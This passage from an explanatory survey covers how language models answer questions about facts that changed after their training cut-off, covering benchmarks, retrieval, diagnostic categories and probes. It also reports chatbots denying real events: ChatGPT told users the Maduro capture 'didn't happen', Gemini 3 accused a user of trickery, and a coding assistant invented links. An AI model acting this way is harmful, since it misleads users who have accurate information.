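Popularity complicates comparisons between the kinds of fact as well. Tang and colleagues measured it by views of a subject's Wikipedia page. Llama recalled already-seen facts better when the subject was popular, but popularity made little difference for the other two kinds. The pages for changed facts averaged about 42,800 views, compared with 24,000 for newly emerged facts and 16,300 for already-seen ones, so obscure subjects are unlikely to explain the low scores on changed facts. A better test would match the groups in advance. Walters and colleagues did this by pairing athletes who had changed club with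 athletes who had not but were similar in league level, tenure and prominence.

### Retrieval compared with continued training

A developer can also put newer facts into the weights. Tang and colleagues tried two methods on the EvoWiki pages, both of which trained a small set of added weights. The first was continued pretraining, in which the model learned to predict the text of the pages. The second was fine-tuning on 552,000 questions and answers that Llama itself had written from the pages. The best closed-book results came from training on the questions first and the pages second. The table gives Llama's scores on single facts, in per cent.

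| Method | Already seen | Changed: current | Changed: outdated | Newly emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book, no further training | 31.61 | 6.96 | 17.65 | 10.84 |
| Closed-book, trained on questions, then pages | 38.58 | 10.25 | 20.94 | 17.27 |
| Contriever, no further training | 77.90 | 48.99 | 23.71 | 72.69 |
| Contriever, trained on questions | 82.85 | 57.22 | 22.14 | 78.85 |
| Contriever, trained on pages | 77.70 | 44.05 | 28.95 | 71.45 |

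For changed facts, training raised the score for current answers by 3.3 points and the score for outdated answers by the same amount. It seems to have taught the model more about each subject without teaching it which answer was the latest. Retrieval produced far larger gains on every kind of fact.

Training and retrieval can work together. When Llama used the Contriever retriever, fine-tuning on questions raised its score on changed facts by eight points, possibly because the model became better at extracting answers. Training on the raw pages lowered the score by five points and led to more outdated answers. Mistral's score hardly changed after the same training, so the drop may be specific to Llama. On chained questions, where retrieval struggled most, training modestly raised Llama's closed-book scores for all three kinds of fact.

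Kim and colleagues had already found the same imbalance with the older T5 model. After six monthly rounds of training on Wikipedia changes, T5 gave the current answer to 2.05% of questions about edited facts and the outdated answer to 2.10%. With retrieval, it gave the current answer to 21.33% and the outdated one to 4.28%. T5 scored between 2% and 3% on both kinds of answer even before the monthly training, so the near-tie alone may reflect little more than guessing. But when given both answers to choose from, the trained models picked the outdated one more than half the time.

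One explanation is that new training adds an answer without deleting the old one. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) tracked facts that a model was trained on one after another. Some facts stopped appearing in the model's answers after it was trained on later ones. The model had learned many of the missing facts from repeated statements, and those facts kept about 69% of the probability increase from their original training.

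In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tried storing dated facts in small added sets of weights and giving the model the current time. They asked 62 pairs of questions, one set before an update and the other after it. Neither version of the method got both questions right in any pair. The same 3-billion-weight Qwen model, without the added weights, got 59 pairs right when the prompt contained the full dated history and all 62 when a search supplied four dated records.

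Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) tested retrieval on a much larger scale in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, using 506,035 questions they collected from Wikidata updates between February and July 2024. They found that retrieval, or ordinary fine-tuning followed by model averaging, could outperform techniques designed to edit facts in the weights. Many of the updates concern old facts, so the overall scores don't separate the three kinds of fact.

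### When old and new text appear together

In EvoWiki, the old answer could come from the model's memory or from the retrieved pages. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the pages in *HoH*. They took factual changes between monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024 and kept the old and new sentence for each. In one comparison, the prompt contained one passage with the current answer and two on a similar topic that didn't answer the question. The researchers then replaced one of these two with an outdated passage.

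| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty. The model made these errors even though the prompt gave the current date and the date of each passage, and told it to prefer the most recent information.

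The order of the passages also affected accuracy, but the better order differed between models. With just one current and one outdated passage, Llama-3.1-70B was right 90.1% of the time when the current passage came first and 75.1% when it came last. Qwen2.5-7B did better with the current passage last, scoring 70.0% compared with 42.1% when it came first.

Better searching solved only part of the problem. A standard word-based search placed a current document among its top five results for 87.1% of questions and an outdated one for 88.4%. Ranking older documents lower reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five to 49.5%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70.2%. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their test may differ from a real web search because their outdated documents are earlier versions of the same article, so they closely resemble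 the current one.

### Whether newer models still do this

*HoH* and EvoWiki both used models from 2024, and more recent studies suggest that strong models rarely keep an old answer when the prompt contains one clear source that contradicts it. In *Three Regimes*, four of five models followed a single supplied source 94–100% of the time, even when they had been confident of a different answer. Facts that change often may be an exception. According to *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), supplied text was less likely to change a model's answer about such facts than about facts that never change. This may be because the training text already contained several competing answers.

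Walters and colleagues ran the closest recent counterpart to EvoWiki. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna and six open-weight configurations on 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest reported cut-off among the models. Each model could search and open pages from a fixed list of ten results per question. Leaving out replies that gave no answer, accuracy on open questions about the changed facts was between 85.8% and 95.4%. On facts that had not changed, it was at least 97%. The gap between changed and already-seen facts remains but is much smaller than in EvoWiki.

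A smaller experiment shows when models still accept outdated facts. The researchers asked three models about 50 footballers and basketball players who had moved in 2026. Each question asked whether a claim naming the player's former club was accurate, for example that Bernardo Silva, who had moved to Real Madrid, plays for Manchester City. The table shows how often each model accepted the outdated claim. Totals vary because some replies were empty.

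| Evidence | Gemma 4 31B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 of 50 | 5 of 30 | 1 of 50 |
| Current Wikipedia page in the prompt | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 8 of 49 |
| Ten search results, with pages it could open | 14 of 50 | 11 of 47 | 16 of 49 |

The current page almost eliminated the error for the two larger models. But gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-8B accepted outdated claims more often with search results than with no evidence, which resembles the rise in EvoWiki's outdated share. The previews in the search results are a likely cause. At least one preview contained the former club for 33 of 47 athletes, and at least one contained the new club for 34. Gemma never opened a page in this test, so it had only the previews as evidence.

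Commercial systems make the same mistake. With OpenAI's own web search, GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, five months after Enrique Lores had replaced him. It ran one search and opened none of the 18 results. Luna is the lightest of the three GPT-5.6 models, and larger ones may do better. Phukan and colleagues found that eight frontier models with search, set to high effort, almost always noticed a recent death when asked about it directly, but did much worse when the request didn't mention it.

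The pattern persists in a weaker form. All but the smallest of these models now nearly always read a single current page correctly, but they are less reliable at choosing between old and new text in a set of search results. None of these newer studies repeats EvoWiki's full design on a leading 2026 model, so it is unclear how much of the original gap between changed and newly emerged facts remains.

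### A reporting template

A useful report gives a separate result for each kind of fact in each condition. For each combination, the tester counts the current answers (C), outdated answers (O), other wrong answers and refusals, which together account for all the questions. The outdated share, O divided by all questions, is how often a user would receive an outdated answer. The version error rate, O / (C + O), is how often the model gives the outdated answer when it gives either the current or the outdated one. A report needs both figures because retrieval can raise the first while lowering the second.

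The table fills in the template with EvoWiki's results for Mistral-7B on single facts. The last two categories share a column because Tang and colleagues did not count refusals separately.

| Kind of fact | Condition | Current | Outdated | Other wrong or refused | Version error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already seen | closed-book | 29.8% | – | 70.2% | – |
| Already seen | open-book | 87.7% | – | 12.3% | – |
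| Already seen | retrieval (Contriever) | 73.1% | – | 26.9% | – |
| Changed | closed-book | 5.8% | 14.1% | 80.1% | 70.7% |
| Changed | open-book | 77.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% | 7.7% |
| Changed | retrieval (Contriever) | 52.4% | 21.6% | 26.0% | 29.2% |
| Newly emerged | closed-book | 10.0% | – | 90.0% | – |
| Newly emerged | open-book | 82.6% | – | 17.4% | – |
| Newly emerged | retrieval (Contriever) | 71.9% | – | 28.1% | – |

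The dashes for already-seen facts apply only if the answer has never changed. If it changed long before the cut-off, the model can still give the earlier answer, and the tester should count those replies too.

The scores are hard to interpret without some details of the test:

- **Model and facts.** The report should give the exact model version, the cut-off and the margin around it, the dates of the snapshots and the number of questions in each row. Single and chained questions need separate tables.
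- **Prompt.** The tester should publish the wording, including any date and any permission to decline. *ViAdminShift* cites a 2025 benchmark, evolveQA, in which models often chose the current answer in multiple choice but gave an outdated one in their own words. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studied outdated answers from four open-weight models that could be shown to know the newer fact. Starting the prompt with a date recovered the newer answer in 61–81% of these cases.
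- **Search.** The age of the collection and the number of passages matter, and so does how often the results contained the current answer, the old one or both. Without the last of these, a reader can't tell whether an outdated answer came from the search results or from memory.
- **Guessing.** The closed-book score on newly emerged facts is a first estimate of how many answers a model can guess. An older model, released before any of the events, gives a cleaner one.

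To test directly whether a passage overrides a stored answer, the tester has to keep the individual replies, since averages can't show this. The tester then picks out the changed facts for which the model gave the outdated answer closed-book, and counts how many of those answers become current once the passage is in the prompt. The sports test by Walters and colleagues comes close to this. Gemma accepted 25 outdated claims when given no evidence and none when the current page was in the prompt.

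## Telling outdated answers from fabricated ones

A wrong answer that used to be right needs a different remedy from one that was never right. To tell them apart, a tester needs an answer key that lists every past correct answer and the dates when it was correct. The outdated share in EvoWiki counts all once-correct answers together, but a model that names the previous coach may have a different fault from one that names the coach before that.

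### Matching an answer to its date

Elbadry and colleagues built such a key from Wikidata. It has 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts concerning heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. Each question names a year between 2010 and 2026, and they kept only years in which one holder served throughout.

To classify an answer, the tester checks whether the fact has changed since the model's cut-off and whether the answer is right for the year in the question. If the answer is wrong, the tester looks for it among the other recorded holders. This gives five categories:

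- **Stable-correct:** the fact has not changed since the cut-off, and the answer is right.
- **Anachronism:** the fact has not changed since the cut-off, but the answer names someone whose term ended before it.
- **Stale recall:** the fact has changed since the cut-off, and the answer names someone whose term ended before it.
- **Obsolete-current:** the fact has changed since the cut-off, and the answer names whoever held the post at the cut-off.
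- **Confabulation:** the fact has changed since the cut-off, and the answer matches no recorded holder.

In the paper's example, A coached a team until 2020, B coached it from 2020 to 2023, and C has coached it since. Two models are asked who coaches the team in 2026.

| Model's answer | Cut-off 2022 (changed fact) | Cut-off 2024 (already-seen fact) |
|---|---|---|
| A | stale recall | anachronism |
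| B | obsolete-current | anachronism |
| C | correct despite the change | stable-correct |
| D, who never coached the team | confabulation | wrong, outside the five categories |

As with Tom Wolf in Pennsylvania, only the model with the later cut-off shows a failure to learn or recall when it names B. A tester who has the wrong cut-off date will misdiagnose the answer.

Llama 2 named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain, which is a real case of stale recall. Christophe Galtier was the coach at the model's cut-off in September 2022, so naming him would have been obsolete-current.

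The five categories cover only 22–46% of the answers from the six models that Elbadry and colleagues tested. Most of the remaining answers were about unchanged facts and were wrong without naming a past holder. Only 7–22% of all answers were stable-correct, so these models knew little about most of the facts.

Two other kinds of answer need their own labels. A model asked who coached the team in 2021 might name C, who arrived later. *TiMoE* (2025) labels such answers "future", alongside its "correct", "past" and "irrelevant" labels. A model can also give both the old and new answers. In *ViAdminShift*, Claude Fable 5.1 named the old province and then mentioned the change in 70% of its answers to plain questions about old addresses. A program that checks only the first province named would count those answers as outdated.

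### What each diagnosis suggests

An outdated answer presented as current suggests that the model learned the fact as it stood when its training text ended. Rewording the question won't help, because the new answer did not exist then. The model needs retrieval or further training to give the current answer.

Correcting stale recall also requires newer information, but there is a second fault, since the model missed a change that happened before its cut-off. If many answers on one subject are stale in this way, the effective cut-off for that subject is probably earlier than the tester assumed.

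A model may give an outdated answer either because it never learned the newer one or because it learned both and favours the older one. The easiest way to tell is to put a date in the question. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, this recovered most of the newer answers that the models knew but did not favour, while an instruction to give the most up-to-date fact recovered only 15–42%. Knowing the newer answer but favouring the older one was fairly rare among the study's 8,746 changes of office-holder. Where a model could produce the newer name when given a date, it favoured the older name in 4–10% of cases when the question had no date.

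The problem is much more common in the Vietnamese province questions, even with current models. *ViAdminShift* tested 67 models and found at least 20 with knowledge of the 2025 reform. When a plain question gave an old address, 14 of those 20 named only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. Adding a date to the question raised this to as much as 100%. Part of the effect may come from the questions, since a question with an address in an abolished district can be read as being about the old boundaries.

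Where the date appears matters. With reasoning off and today's date in the system prompt, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. But adding a date also made Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 move some unaffected places into a neighbouring province, which lowered their accuracy on those places by about 20 points. Tests of this remedy should therefore include facts that haven't changed.

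If a date doesn't help, the model probably needs the newer answer in its prompt. Earlier studies disagreed about whether supplied text can easily override a stored answer when the fact is changeable. Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) reran two of these studies in *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs* and found that the result depended heavily on the dataset. One dataset used Wikipedia edit counts to decide which facts were changeable, and so labelled some permanent facts, such as who directed a film, as changeable. On the other dataset, which used relations that do change, supplied text shifted the models' answers more for changeable facts than for fixed ones. This is encouraging for retrieval, provided the retrieved text is current.

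A fabricated answer suggests that the model has no usable one, so it should search or decline to answer. A correct answer about a changed fact is also worth checking, since the model may have guessed or may have a later cut-off than assumed.

### When the record is at fault

An answer that matches no recorded holder may still name a real one. Wikidata may omit a caretaker coach who served for two months, or the model may use a spelling that the matching program doesn't recognise. Elbadry and colleagues warn about both problems. Their program tries five kinds of match in turn, from the exact name to the surname and then looser rules, and treats an ambiguous result as no match. Loose rules can cause the opposite error by counting a stranger who shares a former coach's surname as that coach.

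An answer labelled a confabulation can have an identifiable cause. In one such example, Llama 2 was asked who coaches the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026 and answered "Bilić". This is probably Slaven Bilić, who coached Lokomotiv Moscow in 2012–13. If so, the model mixed up two clubs with similar names, and adding the city to the question might have prevented the error.

Their example of an anachronism is debatable for another reason. Llama 2 gave Toshiba as the 2020 owner of the computer maker Dynabook, but the answer key accepts only Sharp. Sharp had bought most of the company in 2018, but Toshiba kept about a fifth of it until the summer of 2020.

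The supposedly current reference answer can also be out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found that 24–64% of the reference answers to time-sensitive questions in several older benchmarks were outdated by July 2025.

An answer can match an outdated one by chance. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical findings whose verdict had changed, and scored their answers against both the old and the latest verdicts. There are only a few possible verdicts, so a guess will often match the old one. A model is less likely to guess the name of a team's former coach, so giving that name is better evidence that it remembers the old fact.

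The simplest safeguard is to take a sample of the answers that match nothing in the record and check them by hand, searching for each answer together with the subject of the question. If the question asks who held a post and news reports show that the person named did hold it, the record has a gap. If that person held a similar post elsewhere, the model probably confused two subjects. It is fair to call the answer fabricated only if the search finds no evidence of either.

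### Confidence is a poor sign

Checking every answer against dated records is slow. It would help if models were visibly less certain when their answers were outdated, but often they are not.

Many studies use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well such warning signs work. For a detector of changed facts, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen changed fact gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unchanged one. Suppose three changed facts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unchanged facts score 0.5 and 0.2. The changed fact has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

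One widely used sign is semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They asked a model the same question ten times and grouped the answers by meaning. In its simplest version, with a share p of the answers in each group, the entropy is

−Σ p log p.

Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero, while five different names given twice each have an entropy of log 5, or about 1.6. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing. Using entropy to detect wrong answers gave an average AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks.

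Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for arbitrary answers that vary from one attempt to the next, whereas Elbadry's category depends only on the record. Farquhar and colleagues also say that their method isn't suited to consistent errors learned from training data. Many outdated answers are such errors. A model that has read "Governor Tom Wolf" thousands of times may give his name in all ten attempts, in which case the entropy of its answers will be zero.

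Elbadry and colleagues found that an entropy threshold set at the 80th percentile missed, on average, 55% of stale-recall answers. The models gave 31% of these answers with more certainty than their median correct answer.

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, show why confidence misleads. They took two question-answering systems trained on answers from 2018 and scored them against answers from 2021. Accuracy fell by about half, from 36.0% to 17.4% for one system and from 37.9% to 17.1% for the other. The average gap between confidence and accuracy roughly doubled, from 0.13 to 0.26 and from 0.22 to 0.43. Many of the right answers had changed since 2018, and the unchanged systems' confidence could not reflect that.

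Models can also be confidently wrong even when they hold the right answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that such errors recur across different settings, and *HACK* (2025) found them in larger and instruction-tuned models too. The nearest evidence for a newer model comes from *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on questions with undefined or redefined words. Entropy, stated confidence and disagreement between repeated answers each detected wrong answers with an AUROC of only about 0.62. Those errors were unrelated to dates, but they too came from missing information that the model often failed to detect.

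### A probe for changed facts

Elbadry and colleagues looked for a better sign inside the model. For every token in a text, each layer of the model produces a list of several thousand numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict some property of a fact. If it succeeds, the hidden state contains information about that property.

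The researchers built what they call a drift probe, which predicts whether a fact has changed since the cut-off:

1. They asked the model each question and recorded the hidden state h at the start of its answer, at every layer.
2. They used the Wikidata history to label each question y = 1 if the fact had changed since the model's cut-off and y = 0 if not.
3. The probe computed a probability of change, ŷ = σ(w·h + b), where w is a list of weights, b is a constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.
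4. A program adjusted w and b to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

L = −[y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ)] + λ Σ|wⱼ|.

The part in square brackets penalises confident mistakes. If the probe gives a 90% probability of change, the loss from this part is 0.11 when the fact has changed and 2.30 when it hasn't. The last term pushes most of the weights towards zero, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. λ controls the strength of this push.

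The researchers split the questions by fact, with 80% of the facts for training and 20% for testing, so that all questions about one fact were on the same side. Otherwise the probe could have learned from a question about 2024 that the governor of Pennsylvania had changed, and repeated that label for a question about 2025. They chose the layer and λ using only the training facts.

Questions about changed facts mostly named years after the cut-off, so a probe could score well just by detecting a late year. To reduce reliance on this shortcut, the researchers trained and tested the probe only on questions about years after the model's cut-off year. This lowered the AUROC by 0.09 on average.

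| Model | Cut-off used | AUROC, all years | AUROC, years after the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | September 2022 | 0.975 | 0.914 |
| Mistral-7B | September 2023 | 0.973 | 0.925 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | December 2023 | 0.959 | 0.923 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.827 |
| Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 0.961 | 0.801 |
| Gemma-2-2B | June 2024 | 0.942 | 0.828 |

Methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency averaged 0.49–0.56 on the same task. The drift probe had an advantage because the researchers trained it on the same labels they used in the test. The other methods are designed to detect wrong or uncertain answers. The language models were also wrong about most unchanged facts, and a method that correctly flagged those errors would score badly because only changed facts count as hits.

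The comparison does show that the drift probe measures something other than uncertainty. When the researchers removed the directions in the hidden states that best predicted correctness and uncertainty and then retrained the probe, its AUROC changed by at most 0.002.

A second probe, trained only on outdated (stale-recall) and fabricated (confabulated) answers, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.89–0.99. Some of these results rest on very few examples, since Qwen-2.5 gave only 18 outdated answers in the whole dataset. The probe may also have learned to separate well-documented subjects from obscure ones, because models probably fabricate more about obscure subjects and the records for those subjects are more likely to have gaps.

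### Does the probe detect change or changeability?

A model whose training ended in 2023 cannot contain a record of a coach's dismissal in 2025. The probe must therefore rely on information from before the cut-off that helps predict change, most likely how changeable the fact is.

A language model's hidden states contain information about whether a fact can change. Fierro, Garneau and colleagues (2024), in *MuLan*, trained linear probes on these states to tell changeable facts, such as who holds an office, from permanent ones, such as where someone was born. The probes were right 74–89% of the time on kinds of fact they had not seen in training, compared with 60–64% for a classifier that saw only the words of the question template.

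All the facts in the drift study's main dataset are changeable, so its probe needs finer distinctions, for example between clubs that replace coaches every year and clubs that rarely do. Elbadry and colleagues tested how far past changes alone could go. Their volatility baseline ignores the model and computes

s = 1 − exp(−ρ(t − c)),

where ρ is the number of changes per year before the cut-off c, and t is the year in the question. A club that changed coach four times in eight years has ρ = 0.5, so three years after the cut-off its score is 0.78. A company with one change of chair in 20 years scores 0.14.

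On facts with at least one earlier change, the baseline's AUROC was 0.709 and the probe's was 0.905. The probe also scored higher within each of the four relations, by 0.11 to 0.16. For facts with no recorded earlier change, the baseline cannot rank them and scores 0.5, while the probe scored 0.777.

The probe therefore uses more than the rate of past changes. But that rate is a crude measure of how likely a fact is to change, because it does not account for the current holder's age, how long they have served, or when their term ends. Training text can contain all of this, along with reports of planned departures, so the probe could beat the baseline without detecting anything about the change itself.

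Tests on new kinds of fact support this reading. The researchers extended the dataset to 18 relations, trained the probe on 17 and tested it on the one left out. Its mean AUROC was 0.821, compared with 0.882 when it was trained on all 18. A general sense of how likely things are to change would carry over to new relations like this. The probe also did better on facts whose holders often appeared near dates in a large public text collection (0.945 for the top quarter, 0.782 for the bottom quarter), as expected if it relies on what the model has read about a subject's history.

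Elbadry and colleagues argue that the signal is specific to each model. They asked two models the same questions about facts that changed between the models' cut-offs, then compared the scores from each model's own probe. The model with the earlier cut-off got the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons.

This result is less conclusive than it looks. Each probe was trained on labels based on its own model's cut-off. Many of the questions were probably also in the probes' training data, because several comparisons used more questions than a 20% test set would contain. A better test would train two probes on the hidden states of a single model, one with each set of labels. If their scores differed just as much, the difference would come from the labels.

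The year in the question may still help the probe. The paper's main text defines a changed fact by comparing the answers at the cut-off and in April 2026, whatever year the question names. Its appendix seems to use the answer for the year in the question instead of the April 2026 answer. Under that rule, a question about 2026 is more likely to count as changed than one about 2023. The year is unlikely to explain most of the result, since removing temporal markers from the questions lowered the mean AUROC only from 0.919 to 0.881.

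On this evidence, the probe most likely detects the model's estimate of how changeable a fact is, and that estimate is better than one based on past changes alone.

### Choosing which answers to check

Even an estimate of how changeable a fact is helps a system decide what to look up. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could check only 20% of its answers and chose those with the highest scores. The table shows the share of stale facts that each method found.

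| Method for choosing answers | Stale facts found |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Entropy of the answer's first token | 45% |
| Volatility baseline | 49% |
| Drift probe | 63% |

First-token entropy did much better here than its AUROC of 0.53 for changed facts would suggest, so confidence has some value as a sign, though a weak one. On facts with no earlier change, it found 44%, close to the probe's 48%.

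The simulation supplied the right answer whenever the system checked, which a real search won't always do. The study also reports 76.5% overall accuracy with the probe, but its figures imply that the models got about 65% right without any checking. That is hard to reconcile with the small share of correct answers in the study's counts.

The probe needs access to hidden states, which users of most commercial models don't have, but the volatility baseline needs only dated records. A program can also estimate changeability from the wording of a fact. Zhang and Choi trained one to predict how long a fact would stay true, and its predictions were within three years for 65% of the changeable facts in their test. Lowering a system's confidence in short-lived facts cut its calibration error by 50–60%.

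Some commercial models may already make a similar judgement. *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025) found that whether a question's answer changes over time was the strongest predictor of when GPT-4o searched.

The drift probe has not been tested on anything like a current frontier model. The six models in the study have 2 to 9 billion weights and cut-offs of June 2024 or earlier. Larger models give fewer fabricated answers and may store more about how often a fact changes, so both the errors the probe has to find and the signal it uses could differ.

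## How models handle questions about events after their cut-off

A chatbot with web search has to decide for each question whether to look up the answer. For an event after its cut-off, the only other way to get the answer right is to guess. US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. If someone asks a model with a 2024 cut-off why they did so, it can respond in five ways:

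- It can abstain, by replying that it has no information about such an event.
- It can give an old answer, for example that Maduro is in office and under US sanctions.
- It can invent details of the operation.
- It can deny that the capture happened.
- It can search for news reports and answer from them.

Models differ widely in how often they abstain. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined nearly every question about events after its main fall in accuracy, but Pęzik and colleagues measured a refusal rate of only 13% for Google's small Gemma 3-4B. A post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, describes a coding assistant running Gemini that invented links. It offered to add references about a war to the user's website, but none of the links worked. The assistant then gave reasons for treating 2026 as the future. The ordinary Gemini chatbot gave the same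 user several current links.

### The Maduro denials

Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time on the day of the raid, Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. They were the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, plus Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes the replies. ChatGPT's included "That didn't happen" and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and social media. Perplexity also rejected the premise. Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake, as Gary Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*.

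ChatGPT could have searched the web. When Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked it the same question on 5 January, it did so and answered correctly. In CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), the center argues that OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault lay in an inconsistent decision about when to search. Other answers from the day of ChatGPT's error support this. Two other chatbots handled the question that morning, so reports were probably easy to find, and a Slashdot reader got an up-to-date answer from ChatGPT that afternoon.

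Perplexity's error is harder to explain. A spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud", which led it to spend less computing power on the answer. The reply described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", so it may have used search results a few weeks old.

Both replies did more harm than "I don't know" would have, because they told people who had read accurate news that they had probably fallen for misinformation.

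### Why a true report can look like a false premise

Someone who asks why an event happened assumes that it did. When that assumption contradicts a model's stored knowledge, either the person is mistaken or, if time has passed since the training text ended, the world has changed.

According to CJR, the ChatGPT version that Wired tested had a cut-off of September 2024, 16 months before the raid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of such a capture is 1% in any month, and that people are 1,000 times as likely to ask about a capture that has happened as about one that hasn't. The chance that it has happened by January 2026 is then 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. Being asked about it raises the odds that it is real from about 0.17:1 to about 170:1. But if it is still September 2024, no time has passed in which the capture could have happened, so its starting probability is zero and the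 question can't raise it.

A language model's training text probably biases it in the same direction, although the model doesn't carry out this calculation. Text collected in 2024 can describe the events of 2026 only as plans, forecasts or fiction. A genuine news report from 2026 therefore resembles the fiction in the training text more than it resembles the news.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

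Gemini 3's behaviour fits this explanation. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried the model a day before its release on 18 November 2025. Its training data ran only through 2024, and at first it had no internet connection. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, it rejected the year he gave and accused him of trickery. Access to live information corrected it, and it apologised. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the model describing "a massive case of temporal shock".

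Other users ran into the same problem even though the model had been given the date. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a request for the model to edit a nonfiction newsletter about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the true date, 18 November 2025, but in the summary of its reasoning the model placed that date in the future and treated the newsletter as fiction, partly because it mentioned GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August.

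Search did not remove the problem either, because a model could find the right answer and still treat the search results as hypothetical. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, from February 2026, the blogger Jeff Kaufman asked Gemini 3 Pro who leads the US Department of War. It searched and correctly named Pete Hegseth. But its reasoning noted that the news results were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term, and added, "That screams alternate reality or satire to me." Kaufman found that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after spending a lot of time on the idea that the situation was hypothetical.

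### Two measures of the current year

These anecdotes suggest that a model can have the correct date in its prompt and still treat current events as fiction. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two tests to measure which year models treat as the present.

The first infers the year from grammar. The researchers gave a model the words "In 1960 there", and the same phrase with other years, and recorded the probability of each verb that could come next. For a year in the past, "was" is likely, and for one in the future, "will". The tense-based year is the first year for which

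p(was) + p(were) < p(is) + p(are) + p(will).

The second test asks for the current year in ten different wordings and averages the answers.

Across 13 models without post-training, the tense-based year was on average 0.85 years away from the end of the training data. The perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues was off by 2.71 years on the same models. The comparison is a little unfair because their method dates only a model's Wikipedia text.

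The year a model states comes mostly from post-training. Before post-training, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave an average answer of 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After training on worked examples, it always answered 2023, the most common year in those examples. Adding 200 to every year in the examples changed the answer to 2223.

They then tried to change both years by stating a target year as the current year in the system prompt, testing every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of the model that had seen such statements in training gave the target year 94.6% of the time. Its tense-based year matched the target in only 1.7% of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. Newer and larger models also failed to move both years together.

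| Model | Stated year matched the prompt | Tense-based year matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Editing the small model's weights could change either the year implied by its choice of tense or the year it stated, but no single edit changed both. One edit brought the tense-based year to within six years of each of the eight targets tested, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. The two years also seem to depend on different processing inside the model. The researchers traced the choice of tense to the model's representation of the year in the sentence, but found no comparable location for the stated year that stayed the same across different wordings.

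It is not clear how much this matters in practice, because most of the target years were decades or centuries away from the training data, while a deployed model usually has to adjust by only a year or two. The study also didn't test whether models with a fixed tense-based year are more likely to deny recent events, so it offers a possible explanation for the Gemini 3 cases but doesn't establish their cause.

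### Aligning answers to a chosen year

A model's weights may also hold answers to the same question from different years. An earlier study, *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024), tried to control which one the model gives. It turned Wikipedia tables into 20,148 questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The largest Llama 2 model's answers best matched those from 2019, about three years before its 2022 cut-off.

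The researchers tried three ways to make the model answer questions as of 2022. In the first, the prompt named the year and included five example questions with answers. In the second, they fine-tuned the model on the 2022 answers to 5,000 questions that it already had some chance of getting right. The third, adaptive fine-tuning, trained the model on the latest answer it seemed to know for each question and taught it to state the year of that answer first.

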